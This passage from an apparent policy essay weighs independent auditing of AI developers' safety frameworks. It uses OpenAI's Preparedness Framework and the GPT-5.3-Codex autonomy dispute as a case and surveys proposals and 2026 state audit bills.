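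Her best evidence about incentives is a statement by Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI faced a similar incentive in February. If it had found that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, it would have needed misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework, and it had already conceded that its monitoring was inadequate. That incentive is a good reason to have someone else check its experts' answer, though it doesn't show that the answer was biased.

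Gallagher takes financial auditing as her model. A nonprofit board of experts writes American accounting standards, a federal regulator oversees the board, and companies do not write the rules that auditors hold them to. For AI, she cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, under which the government would decide what results it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

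She also warns that auditing is of little use if the standards lack substance. The Preparedness Framework illustrates the problem. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be in its safeguards, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". An auditor could easily have checked whether a Safeguards Report was missing, but could hardly have judged whether the safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI never published a standard for judging them.

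Dean Ball, by contrast, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* identifies him as a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. According to Gallagher, he thinks that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead. She concedes that he is probably right that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards.

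Ball's argument applies well to long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it in February 2026, and legislators writing a threshold in 2025 would have had even less information. But the argument doesn't justify making a company the only judge of what its own policy means. In December 2025, when OpenAI was already preparing for a High model, an independent reviewer could have asked whether that rating would require misalignment safeguards. OpenAI would only have needed to clarify its wording, not develop a new technical standard, and it could have done so before the answer affected a launch.

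Stricter enforcement can also lead companies to promise less. Anthropic wrote a thinner document to satisfy SB 53 than the policy it already had, and OpenAI's legally binding framework now lacks the rule that caused this dispute. If independent checks came without minimum standards, companies with vague promises would pass them most easily. That is the strongest reason to accept Gallagher's claim that outside verification and outside standards depend on each other.

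Three audit measures of 2026 would probably not have decided the dispute either. None was in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and their terms also limit what they could have done:

- Illinois SB 315 is another state's law. An auditor working under it could not have ruled on whether OpenAI broke California's.
- California SB 813, in its 2025 form, relied on developers choosing to seek certification from private bodies. OpenAI could have declined.
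- California AB 1405, in its 2025 form, dealt with the registration and conduct of AI auditors. It did not oblige a developer to hire one.
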